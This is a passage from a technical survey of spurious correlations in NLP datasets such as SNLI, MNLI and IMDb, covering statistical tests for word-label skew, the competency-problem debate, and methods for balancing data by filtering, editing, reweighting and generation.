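| Change from premise to hypothesis | Examples | Training pairs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject | man/woman, dog/cat | 1,235 | contradiction (91.1%) |
| Opposite verb | standing/sitting | 695 | contradiction (92.6%) |
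| Added adjective | "tall", "sad" | 1,945 | neutral (72.1%) |
| Added phrase | "to work", "on vacation" | 1,411 | neutral (71.4%) |
| New opening | "there is", "there are" | 1,725 | entailment (63.0%) |
| More general subject | a man/a person | 9,009 | entailment (45.7%) |

These groups support the earlier explanation for "cat". They also suggest that "to" is correlated with neutral because workers added purposes, and that "there" is correlated with entailment because workers rewrote captions as "there is". The percentages may be slightly too high, because Friedman and colleagues used the same examples to choose the groups and to measure them.

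They also tried ignoring which words correspond. For instance, they looked for any pair with "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis, which would include a premise about a man feeding ducks and a hypothesis about a man feeding a human. The simpler features matched more examples but were less strongly correlated with the label.

The method also groups different expressions of the same cue. In IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, a single symbol covered scores out of ten, letter grades and star ratings. Of the 429 reviews with one of the top negative ratings, 96.8% were negative. Another group contained durations such as "30 minutes" and "2 hours", and 76.7% of the 1,412 reviews with these were negative.

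The main limitation is computation time, which for sentence pairs grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. Friedman and colleagues left out about 20% of SNLI's pairs because they were too long. The synchronous grammar also requires that one tree describe both sentences, which becomes less plausible as their structures diverge.

### Rules proposed by a language model

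In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose the features. For MNLI, they gave GPT-4o small batches drawn from 5,000 training examples, without labels, and asked for surface patterns that the task doesn't require. Each proposal came with a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair, so checking for a feature doesn't require a language model. One such feature is whether the two sentences share more than two words.

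GPT-4o produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and near-identical descriptions left 395. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each piece of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. This left 301 rules. Ravuru and Srivastava merged rules only if they had similar descriptions and matched many of the same examples, which reduced the total to 172.

They used 70% of the examples to search for associations and kept the other 30% for replication. For each rule and label, they applied Fisher's exact test, which compares examples that match the rule with those that don't. The test calculates the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, so it suits rare features better than z, which relies on an approximation. They controlled the false discovery rate at 5% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The largest p-value to pass was 0.00399,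 whereas a Bonferroni correction would have required about 0.0001. A rule also needed at least five matches and an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and it had to meet the same odds ratio and remain significant in the held-out examples.

Ravuru and Srivastava then applied two more filters. The first removed any rule that matched more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that it was part of the label's definition. The second removed rules with a precision (the proportion of matching examples that have the label) below 35%. The second filter does little for MNLI, where chance alone gives 33%. The first matters more, because a limit of 85% would have removed one of the final rules, that the sentences share more than two words, which matched 88.5% of entailments. They then scored the remaining rules on odds ratio, coverage and precision, grouped those that tended to occur together and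 kept the ten best.

Three of the ten linked word overlap to entailment, and one linked negation in the hypothesis to contradiction. Another linked the neutral label to hypotheses more than 1.5 times as long as their premises. The other five linked contradiction to combinations of words, mostly absolute terms such as "all" and "never".

The top-ranked rule required "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio was 10, but its published precision and coverage imply only about six matches in the held-out data, five of them contradictions. Six examples would include at least five contradictions about 1.8% of the time by chance. The rule had already passed the first stage, so the association may well be real, but its strength is very uncertain. If only four of the six were contradictions, the odds ratio would be about 4. The rule was also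 the only one of the ten with no significant effect on either trained model when Ravuru and Srivastava edited it out of examples.

The rediscovery of word overlap and length is less impressive because the prompt mentions both as things a rule could check, and GPT-4o may have seen published descriptions of MNLI's artifacts during training. But the results don't depend entirely on GPT-4o, since nine of the original ten rules also appeared among the candidates with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

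The filters also can't show whether a feature is relevant. On IMDb, ten rules based on words such as "superb" and "terrible" passed the filters, and these words raise the same question as "amazing".

### Comparing the rules with PMI

Ravuru and Srivastava compared their rules with PMI on CivilComments. The ten highest-scoring words by PMI were all insults, and none named any of the eight identities in the dataset's annotations. Their own ten rules covered six of the eight, missing only male and female, even though the pipeline never used the identity annotations. Insults may be so closely tied to toxicity that they fill the top ten, in which case a longer list might have included some identity terms.

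To see whether this difference mattered, they used each set of features to divide the training data into groups, took an equal number of examples from each group, and retrained only BERT's last layer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Features used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97 ± 1.32% | 92.59 ± 0.02% |
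| Ten words by PMI | 64.80 ± 6.91% | 90.44 ± 1.04% |
| Language-model proposals without validation | 65.10 ± 4.21% | 89.71 ± 0.53% |
| PMI words that passed validation | 68.19 ± 0.85% | 90.51 ± 0.15% |
| UNMASK rules | 71.84 ± 1.94% | 90.99 ± 0.33% |

Statistical validation seems to have helped PMI, mainly by making the results more consistent, but three runs are too few to be sure. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the remaining 3.65-point gap to the richer features a language model can propose. However, the 71.84% comes from nine rules, after they dropped a tenth that failed a test on the trained model. With all ten statistically validated rules, the figure was 70.67 ± 2.79%, which overlaps with the result for validated PMI words.

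The ranking reversed under another training method, product of experts, which trains a weak model on the suspect features alone. It combines the weak model's predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model learns less from examples that those features already explain. Worst-group accuracy was 65.96 ± 0.99% with the UNMASK rules and 69.34 ± 1.09% with the PMI words.

The reversal came from a trade-off between two kinds of error. For all eight identities, the model trained with the UNMASK rules wrongly flagged a smaller share of non-toxic comments but missed a larger share of toxic ones, compared with the average of the three simpler feature sets. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this happened because the rules weakened the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. Averaged over all 16 combinations of identity and label, the accuracies were within 0.6 points of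 each other, so the ranking depended mostly on which combination happened to be the worst for each feature set.

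## The claim that no single feature should predict the label

A significant z-statistic doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the dataset. Normally someone would also have to judge whether each word is relevant to the task, but Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. If they are right, every word with a significant z-statistic is an artifact.

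Their name for such a task is a competency problem. In the simplest case, there are two labels and each feature is either present or absent. The condition is

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1/2, for every feature i

Here y is the label, and xᵢ = 1 means that the example contains feature i. With three labels, the value is 1/3. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) relaxes the condition, requiring only that each feature be independent of the label, which also covers datasets where some labels are more common.

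In a dataset of four equally common film reviews, "was great" and "wasn't dull" are favourable, while "wasn't great" and "was dull" are unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but the two words in a review together determine it.

### From composition to an even split

The argument starts from the premise that a sentence's meaning comes from how its parts combine, and that each part reveals little about the whole. Context can also reverse what a word suggests. "Amazing" is usually praise, but it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues conclude that if the word still predicts the label in a dataset, the correlation reflects something other than linguistic competence, such as the habits of the people who wrote the texts. A test of understanding should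 remove this correlation, because a model could use it without working out how the words combine.

The argument is weak where it goes from "context can reverse this word" to "context reverses it half the time". A speaker may know that "amazing" can be sarcastic and also know that it rarely is. Gardner and colleagues would reply that they don't want to test knowledge of how often people use a word sarcastically. That is a reasonable choice for a test, but it makes the even split a design goal rather than a fact about language.

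The argument also depends on what counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly treat individual words as features and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Eisenstein points out that in some languages one word can have a complex meaning built from several parts. Even in English, "unhelpful" combines "helpful" with a negating prefix.

### A model of selective writing

Gardner and colleagues model human bias as rejection sampling to explain how predictive words get into a dataset. A person draws an example from a distribution that meets the competency condition. If the example has a certain feature and label 0, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. The person keeps all other examples.

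Suppose that 1,000 of the drawn examples contain the feature. About 500 have label 1, and the person keeps them all. Of the 500 with label 0, the person keeps 500(1 − r). Among the kept examples with the feature, the proportion with label 1 is therefore

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 500 / (500 + 500(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Gardner and colleagues derive the same result from a recurrence. Let f be the frequency of the feature before any rejection, and q the probability that a kept example has both the feature and label 1. The person starts over after a rejection, which has probability fr/2, so q = f/2 + (fr/2)q, and therefore q = f/(2 − fr). By the same reasoning, the probability that a kept example has the feature, with either label, is (2f − fr)/(2 − fr). Dividing q by this probability gives 1/(2 − r).

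With r = 0.1, the proportion is 0.526. The expected z for such a skew reaches the corrected threshold of 4.96 when the word occurs n = (4.96 × (2 − r)/r)² times.

| Probability of discarding (r) | Proportion with label 1 | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 974,000 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 8,900 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 221 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 37 |

A word with exactly this many occurrences would pass only about half the time, because its observed proportion could fall on either side of the expected one.

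Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the deviation. The proportion stays at 1/(2 − r) however large the dataset becomes, and only the random variation around it shrinks. In the derivation, a larger dataset raises only the chance of detecting the deviation, although the abstract of *Competency Problems* describes realistic datasets as deviating increasingly from the condition as they grow.

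The paper also contains a small error in the variance of the observed proportion. The correct value is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). The published formula squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² before dividing by n, so it gives a quarter of the correct variance when r = 0. The z-test uses its own standard error, so the mistake doesn't affect the scan of SNLI.

Recruiting more writers reduces only the biases that they don't share. If one person avoids "amazing" in unfavourable reviews and another avoids it in favourable ones, their biases partly cancel. Gardner and colleagues don't expect biases to cancel when they come from common stereotypes, general word usage or instructions that everyone reads.

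They claim only that rejection sampling approximates the result of the writing process, not that it describes what goes on in a writer's mind. The word "nobody" shows why they need this caveat. SNLI has 2,368 contradiction pairs with "nobody". If the three labels were equally likely, it should also have about 4,736 other pairs with the word, but it has 13. Taken literally, the model implies that workers discarded 99.7% of their other pairs about nobody, when they probably never thought of them.

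The larger problem is that the model can't be used to test its own assumption. It starts from an even split between labels for every word, so any skew is treated as the result of rejection. A word that appears mostly in favourable reviews because of its meaning produces the same numbers as a word skewed by biased data collection.

### Three hard cases

"Amazing" is an example of this. In the balanced sample of IMDb reviews that Ravuru and Srivastava used, 83% of reviews with "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" were favourable. People seldom call a bad film amazing, which is a simpler explanation than the rejection model's, under which someone discarded about 80% of the unfavourable reviews containing these words.

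In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a reader needs defaults of this kind. Without further context, someone who asks who the president of the United States is wants the name of the current president. The right answer changes if the conversation is about 2019 or the television drama *The West Wing*, but a reader who assumed nothing would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore consider it a mistake to remove every such correlation from training data.

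Schwartz and Stanovsky also show how a default can mislead. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, the film was different from what they had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the film was better or worse, but the model labelled it favourable with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating each word's influence all ranked "great" or "surprise" in the top three. A single example can't show how common the problem is. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that could decline to answer or ask for more context.

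Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "spurious". Schwartz and Stanovsky found that some researchers use it for correlations with no apparent reason, others use it for correlations that don't generalise, and Gardner and colleagues use it for every correlation between a single word and a label. "Cat" as a sign of contradiction is spurious in all three senses. "Amazing" as a sign of praise has an obvious reason, and how well it generalises depends on how often people negate it or use it sarcastically in new texts.

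The competency assumption is more convincing for "not" in natural language inference, where the right label depends on the premise, as it does with "nobody". Yet in Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI sample, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with 33% expected by chance. Deleting "not" from a particular hypothesis usually changes the right answer, even though the word's presence alone shouldn't predict the label.

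Gardner and colleagues found an exception to this claim when they scanned verb-preposition pairs. With "have" and "of", English allows almost no choice about where the prepositional phrase attaches, so they don't count the skew in the labels as an artifact. Some other pairs are ambiguous. With "go" and "for", the phrase attaches to the noun in a sentence about a year that is going to be great for Fujairah, and to the verb in one about going to a lounge for dinner.

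As this exception shows, the general argument applies only to features that context can reverse, and finding out whether context can reverse a given feature requires knowledge of the language. Gardner and colleagues treat the verb and preposition as a single feature in this scan, although one could object that they are two words.

The other significant pairs may still include real artifacts. Many pairs that also occur in a contrast set (test sentences that researchers edited slightly, often to change the answer) were above or close to the significance threshold. Gardner and colleagues suggest that reliance on these pairs could explain why parsers did poorly on the contrast set, though they didn't test this.

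### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein used a toy grammar to separate two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "spurious". A feature is uninformative if it is independent of the label in the data. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature, and nothing else in the example, would never change the label.

Each sentence in the grammar has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The subject determines what the sentence is about, and the verb and adjective together determine whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The grammar chooses the subject and sentiment together, with these probabilities:

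| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

A feature can be informative about a label that is counterfactually invariant to it. If α = 0.6, 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, so "pizza" is informative about sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged, so sentiment is counterfactually invariant to the subject.

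Two more parameters control negation. A positive sentence uses a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence uses a plain verb and a negative adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). The table shows what can be inferred about the label from each word if the grammar always produces the intended kind of verb and adjective.

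| β₊ | β₋ | Positive, given a negated verb | Positive, given a positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Negation is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, meaning that it is equally common in positive and negative sentences. The adjective is uninformative only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. If β₊ = 0.9, this would require people to express 90% of their complaints by negating praise. Both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, so that half of all sentences contain a negation. For every feature to be uninformative, α must also be 0.

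The balanced case also shows that changing a feature can flip the label even when that feature alone doesn't predict it. With both parameters at 1/2, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts sentiment on its own, but negating the verb in any sentence reverses its sentiment, and so does swapping "delicious" for "disappointing". The same is true of the four film reviews above.

Eisenstein concludes that words will be informative about the label in almost any realistic dataset, including those with no bias in any reasonable sense. Larger grammars add more conditions, which makes a perfect balance even less likely. He recommends looking for features that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, such as "pizza". Its correlation with the label could easily reverse among reviewers with other tastes, whereas "delicious" would stop indicating praise only if its meaning changed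 or people started using it differently.

These two properties still don't explain why researchers worry more about "not" than about "delicious". In the toy grammar, the linking verb and the adjective both affect the label, and a dataset builder could make either one uninformative by adjusting the β parameters. Eisenstein suggests that considering many tasks at once might lead to a principle that each word should ideally inform only a few labels directly.

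The grammar also treats the text as the cause of the label, as when an annotator reads a review and then judges it. In SNLI, however, workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Eisenstein notes that invariance needs a different definition when the label causes the text. The question is then whether a part of the text would change if the label did.

### Necessary and irrelevant features

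*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no question of invariance with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, given an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label, given an example that has neither. Both are averages over the contexts where the feature might appear.

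A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because readers can replace "Spielberg" with another name without judging the review's sentiment differently. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. In natural language inference, "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. If the premise is that a sum grows hefty over time and the hypothesis is that it will not grow, readers must know whether "not" is there to determine the label. But inserting "not" into an arbitrary hypothesis won't reliably create a contradiction.

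They estimated necessity for three features by masking the feature, having RoBERTa fill the gap with something else and labelling the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 randomly sampled examples, so the true value for negation could be from about 0.6 to 0.9, but it is clearly higher than the value for punctuation.

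These estimates seem to conflict with Ravuru and Srivastava, who call negation and word overlap logically independent of the inference relation, but the difference comes mostly from how each study edited the sentences. Joshi and colleagues let a model insert a different word, which usually changed the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava removed the negation word but required the new sentence to keep the original label. A model that labels sentences by their meaning should often change its answer after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second.

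BERT's predicted probability of contradiction fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points when Ravuru and Srivastava removed negation words, which suggests the model relied too much on the words themselves. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, so changes of meaning in edits like the other six might explain part of the drop. On IMDb, they had enough examples to test eight of their ten patterns of sentiment words, and none had a significant effect. That result comes from one training run, and it doesn't show that the model ignored sentiment words, because the edited reviews still had to express the same sentiment and probably used other words to do so.

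### What remains in a model after balancing

If a task requires a feature, training on data where that feature by itself no longer predicts the label shouldn't make a model discard it. Joshi and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network and sequences of ten symbols. In one version of the task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, so the presence of the symbol 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols matched or a 2 was present, but not both.

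They varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label, then measured how easily a simple classifier could detect it from the network's internal representation. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as the correlation weakened. When it was necessary, it remained easy to detect even with no correlation. In that last case, the 2 met the competency condition even though the network needed it.

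They repeated the measurement with RoBERTa on MNLI. As an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of hypotheses until it appeared in 25% of the pairs, and 90% of those pairs were neutral. The table gives the compression score, which reflects how much the model's representation shortens a description of which examples have the feature. A higher score means the feature is easier to extract.

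| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Subsampling drops examples until the feature and label are independent. Debiased focal loss gives more weight to examples where the feature doesn't predict the label, and group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. None of the four methods made word overlap or negation harder to extract. All except debiased focal loss made "!!" harder to extract. After subsampling, a simple classifier could still detect "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, so the model had not discarded it entirely.

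The comparison on MNLI is not completely fair, because "!!" is an artificial mark at the end of a sentence and overlap is a relation between two sentences. The symbol experiment avoids this problem by using the same feature in both versions. Joshi and colleagues also erased features directly from RoBERTa's representation. Erasing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, while erasing "!!" had little effect.

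Necessary features also make it harder to test for reliance. If changing a feature often changes the right answer, a change in the model's prediction is not evidence of a fault. A test can instead keep the feature and vary the label, but then something else in the example has to change too. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap was 93.6% for pairs from MNLI but 56.2% for pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so some of RoBERTa's errors there may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

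Recent work applies the same two ideas to the decisions of language models rather than to correct labels. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examines the three features that a model cites to explain each decision. It ranks them once by how likely the decision is to change when the feature changes, and once by how likely the decision is to stay the same when the feature remains. The two rankings don't always agree, even for models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a feature's importance to a model depends on which test a researcher runs.

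### Deciding which correlations matter

The z-test is valid without the competency assumption. The assumption matters only when someone calls a significant skew an artifact. Eisenstein describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense.

An even split can hide a distortion if two effects cancel. Suppose reviewers normally use "not" in 60 unfavourable reviews for every 40 favourable ones. If the collection process loses a third of those unfavourable reviews, 40 of each remain and the test finds no correlation.

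Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without domain knowledge, but this knowledge needn't be a complete causal model of language. For instance, a dataset builder may know that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in the film. If an actor's name is significantly correlated with the label, the builder has a good reason to balance it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to "delicious" in a restaurant review, though a builder who wants to test how well a model handles negation and sarcasm might still balance that word.

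Sometimes the reason for removing a correlation is the harm it could cause. Schwartz and Stanovsky generally oppose removing defaults from training data, but they make an exception for social stereotypes. Text may well associate certain professions with one gender, but they see good reason to keep models from learning that association, especially in public-facing uses such as translation and automated financial decisions.

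## Balancing a dataset feature by feature

Dataset builders can balance a feature in four ways. They can add examples in which it appears with its less common labels, filter out examples in which it appears with its usual label, edit existing examples, or reweight them so that some count more than others during training.

Each method has a different drawback. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 pairs with other labels. Balancing the word by adding data would take about 4,720 new entailed and neutral pairs. Filtering would leave only about 20 pairs with the word, and Gardner and colleagues warn that in such extreme cases filtering can effectively remove the feature from the data. Editing would require rewriting about 1,570 contradictions so that they kept "nobody" but had another label. Reweighting leaves the text unchanged, but each of the 13 exceptions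 would have to count about 360 times as much as a contradiction. All four methods also affect the balance of every other word in those pairs.

### Balancing words and pairs of words

Schwartz and Stanovsky use two small constructed examples to argue that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much can leave a model nothing to learn.

The first is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Like the four film reviews described earlier, the set is balanced for single words. A model could fit it by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four word pairs. A model that memorised the pairs would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have to guess the label of "good", which contains no pair.

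The second construction shows the danger of also balancing pairs of words, which is the obvious remedy. It uses the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| First input | Second input | Label in the original set | Label in the added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are balanced for single inputs, and a model can learn the function from the pairs. Balancing the pairs means adding each one again with the opposite label, which leaves no information about the function in the data. By the same reasoning, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove the spurious correlations and keep enough signal.

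The XOR example is less damaging for language than it looks, because the added examples are mislabelled and no careful builder would include them. A builder can also balance a pair without false labels by adding longer texts, such as "not very good" as a negative example to offset "very good". Schwartz and Stanovsky rule this out by assuming that balancing is the last step and that nobody can add longer texts afterwards.

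Schwartz and Stanovsky's third argument, described earlier, is that balancing keeps a model from learning defaults. A model trained on equal numbers of happy and unhappy gift recipients, for example, would have no basis for guessing how a recipient felt when the text didn't say. They concede that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and that filtering also makes training more efficient.

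### How often an edit should change the label

Editing is attractive because a small change to an example can produce a similar text with a different label. Gardner and colleagues analyse a procedure in which someone picks a random example, changes it slightly and labels the result. They define a word's edit sensitivity, s, as the probability that the label changed, given that the word appears in the edited text.

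Suppose that a proportion p of the original examples with a certain word are positive, and that the edits leave the word in place. After editing, the proportion is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If p is 80%, changing a quarter of the labels lowers it to 65%, and changing half lowers it to 50%. Changing all of them lowers it to 20%, which is just as skewed in the other direction.

The full proposition also covers edits that add or remove a word. The edited examples are balanced for that word only if the original data had no bias, the edits change the label exactly half the time, or every edit adds or removes the word. The first condition leaves nothing to fix, and the last would require inserting every word into every text that lacked it, which would produce nonsense. The practical advice is therefore to change about half the labels.

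The proof assumes that a word's presence, its chance of being changed and its edit sensitivity are independent of each other and across words. Gardner and colleagues say that human edits can't realistically meet this assumption, and that violating it can introduce bias into unbiased data. They treat the result as a guideline and recommend checking the edited data for new artifacts.

They compared it with edits that an earlier project had made to two datasets. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, and many words in its original questions were skewed towards "yes". After the edits, almost none had a significant skew. The median edit sensitivity was 0.429, at which the formula would reduce a 70% skew to about 53%. In IMDb, the median was 1.00 because every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews showed no apparent improvement over the originals. One likely reason is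 that editors reversed a review by replacing its sentiment words. If "amazing" becomes "terrible" whenever a review turns negative, both words keep their usual labels.

The two datasets are consistent with the proposition but are too few to confirm it. The advice applies only to the edited examples. If a builder keeps the originals and every edit reverses the label, any word the edits leave in place appears equally often with both labels in the combined data. Changing only half the labels would reduce the 80% skew in the combined data only to 65%.

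### A test for reliance on the usual label

None of this shows whether balanced data produce a model that relies less on the balanced features. To find out, Serrano and colleagues needed a test that would work on ordinary held-out data, which contain the same correlations as the training data.

They took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in the training set. They put a test example in one group if it contained one of these words and had the label associated with that word, and in a second group if it contained one of the words and had a different label. An example with several of the words could belong to both groups. A model that relied on the words should be more accurate on the first group.

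A permutation test calculates how often a gap at least as large would arise if the model's correct answers were distributed at random between the groups. Suppose a model is right on 9 of 10 usual-label examples and 5 of 10 unusual-label ones. If the 14 correct answers were distributed at random among the 20 examples, at least 9 would land in the usual-label group about 7% of the time. With ten times as many examples and the same accuracies, the probability would be less than one in a hundred million. The p-value depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the gap, so p-values from different datasets are a poor guide to which model is more biased.

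The test also assumes that the two groups are equally difficult apart from the words. If the unusual-label examples are odder or more often mislabelled, a model would do worse on them even if it didn't use the words.

### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano and colleagues chose reweighting because machine-written examples could have introduced new artifacts. They looked for a set of non-negative weights qᵢ, one per training example and adding up to 1, that would satisfy

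(total weight of examples with word j and label y) / (total weight of examples with word j) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every word j and label y. Thousands of overlapping words make an exact solution unlikely, so they minimised the sum of the squared deviations. During training, they multiplied each example's contribution to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by its weight times the number of examples. They had to leave out a few words, such as "recess" in SNLI, that never occurred with one of the labels, since no weights can balance those.

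The table shows the average absolute deviation from an even split before and after reweighting. The last two columns give a similar measure for 200 randomly chosen bigrams that the reweighting was not designed to balance.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Words, before | Words, after | Bigrams, before | Bigrams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
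| Quora question pairs | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

Reweighting made MNLI nearly four times as unbalanced. Serrano and colleagues suggest that MNLI already had so little bias that it was difficult to reduce further. That doesn't explain why the imbalance grew, since equal weights would have kept it at 0.022. The optimisation may have failed, or it may have reduced the squared deviations while increasing the absolute ones in the table. Either way, the result doesn't prove that MNLI can't be balanced.

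They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each version of the other three datasets. To rule out bias from pretraining, they also trained one LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from scratch on each version. Reweighting changed RoBERTa's validation accuracy by only about a point. The table shows the p-values from the permutation test.

| Model | Dataset | Original weights | Adjusted weights |
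|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa-large | QNLI | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-large | Quora | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM | SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM | QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM | Quora | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

The evidence of bias weakened in every case except the LSTM trained on Quora. (The paper describes a rise in the LSTMs' p-values, but its table shows that this one fell.) Only RoBERTa on QNLI ended up with no significant gap, and its gap was already doubtful before balancing.

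P-values this small make it hard to see how much changed. On a normal scale, RoBERTa's gap on SNLI fell from 10–12 standard errors to about 7.5, so the difference in accuracy probably shrank by between a quarter and two-fifths. That is a real but modest improvement, given that most of the tested words had become much better balanced.

Serrano and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining bias. The first is that the unusual examples may be poor or too few. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal what anyone's "favorite" thing is, so the few pairs that contain "favorite" but aren't labeled neutral may be of poor quality. Even if they are good, giving a small number of examples more weight doesn't add variety. This explanation also raises a problem for the permutation test, because if the unusual examples in the test set are of poor quality too, part of the gap may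 have nothing to do with reliance on words.

The second explanation is that a model can learn the old correlations through bigrams, as in the four-phrase example. Bigrams did become less balanced in all three datasets, but some of that may be a side effect of unequal weights. A bigram that occurs three times, once with each label, becomes unbalanced if those three examples have different weights. Serrano and colleagues sampled uniformly from all bigrams that occur with every label, so many of the sampled bigrams were probably rare. They did not test either explanation directly.

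They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. The experiment supports this for reweighting by single words, but it provides less evidence about methods that add new examples or balance larger features.

Repeating examples gives them more weight in much the same way. In *No More Distractions*, Chen (2024) duplicated SNLI pairs in which ten strongly skewed words appeared with their less common labels, which increased the training set from 550,152 to 597,580 pairs. The highest z-statistic for any word fell from 80 to 58, and the accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model, rose from 89.15% to 89.67%. For "friends", accuracy on pairs with the less common labels rose from 71% to 75%. The study was a class project that trained only one model on each version of the dataset, so the small overall gain could easily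 be due to chance.

### Filtering examples written by a model

The strongest support for balancing comes from a method that addresses both explanations that Serrano and colleagues proposed. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) generated new examples with a language model and balanced other features as well as single words.

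They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 text generator, to produce a premise, a label and a hypothesis. A RoBERTa-large model trained on the original dataset then discarded examples whose labels it considered unlikely. The remaining examples went through a procedure called z-filtering:

1. Calculate the z-statistic of every feature in the examples accepted so far.
2. List the features with the highest z-statistics for each label.
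3. Take a new batch and reject any example that contains a feature on the list for its own label.
4. Add the rest to the accepted set and repeat until no examples are left.

The features included words, bigrams, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, and the overlap between the two sentences. They also included the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT model, which can reflect cues that nobody has identified.

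At first, z-filtering removed about 85% of the examples generated for SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned to reproduce SNLI's artifacts. Adding its output unfiltered would have strengthened the correlations. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to make it less likely to produce words that contributed to a skew.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on the SNLI test set and on its "hard" subset, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

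| Training method and data | SNLI | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
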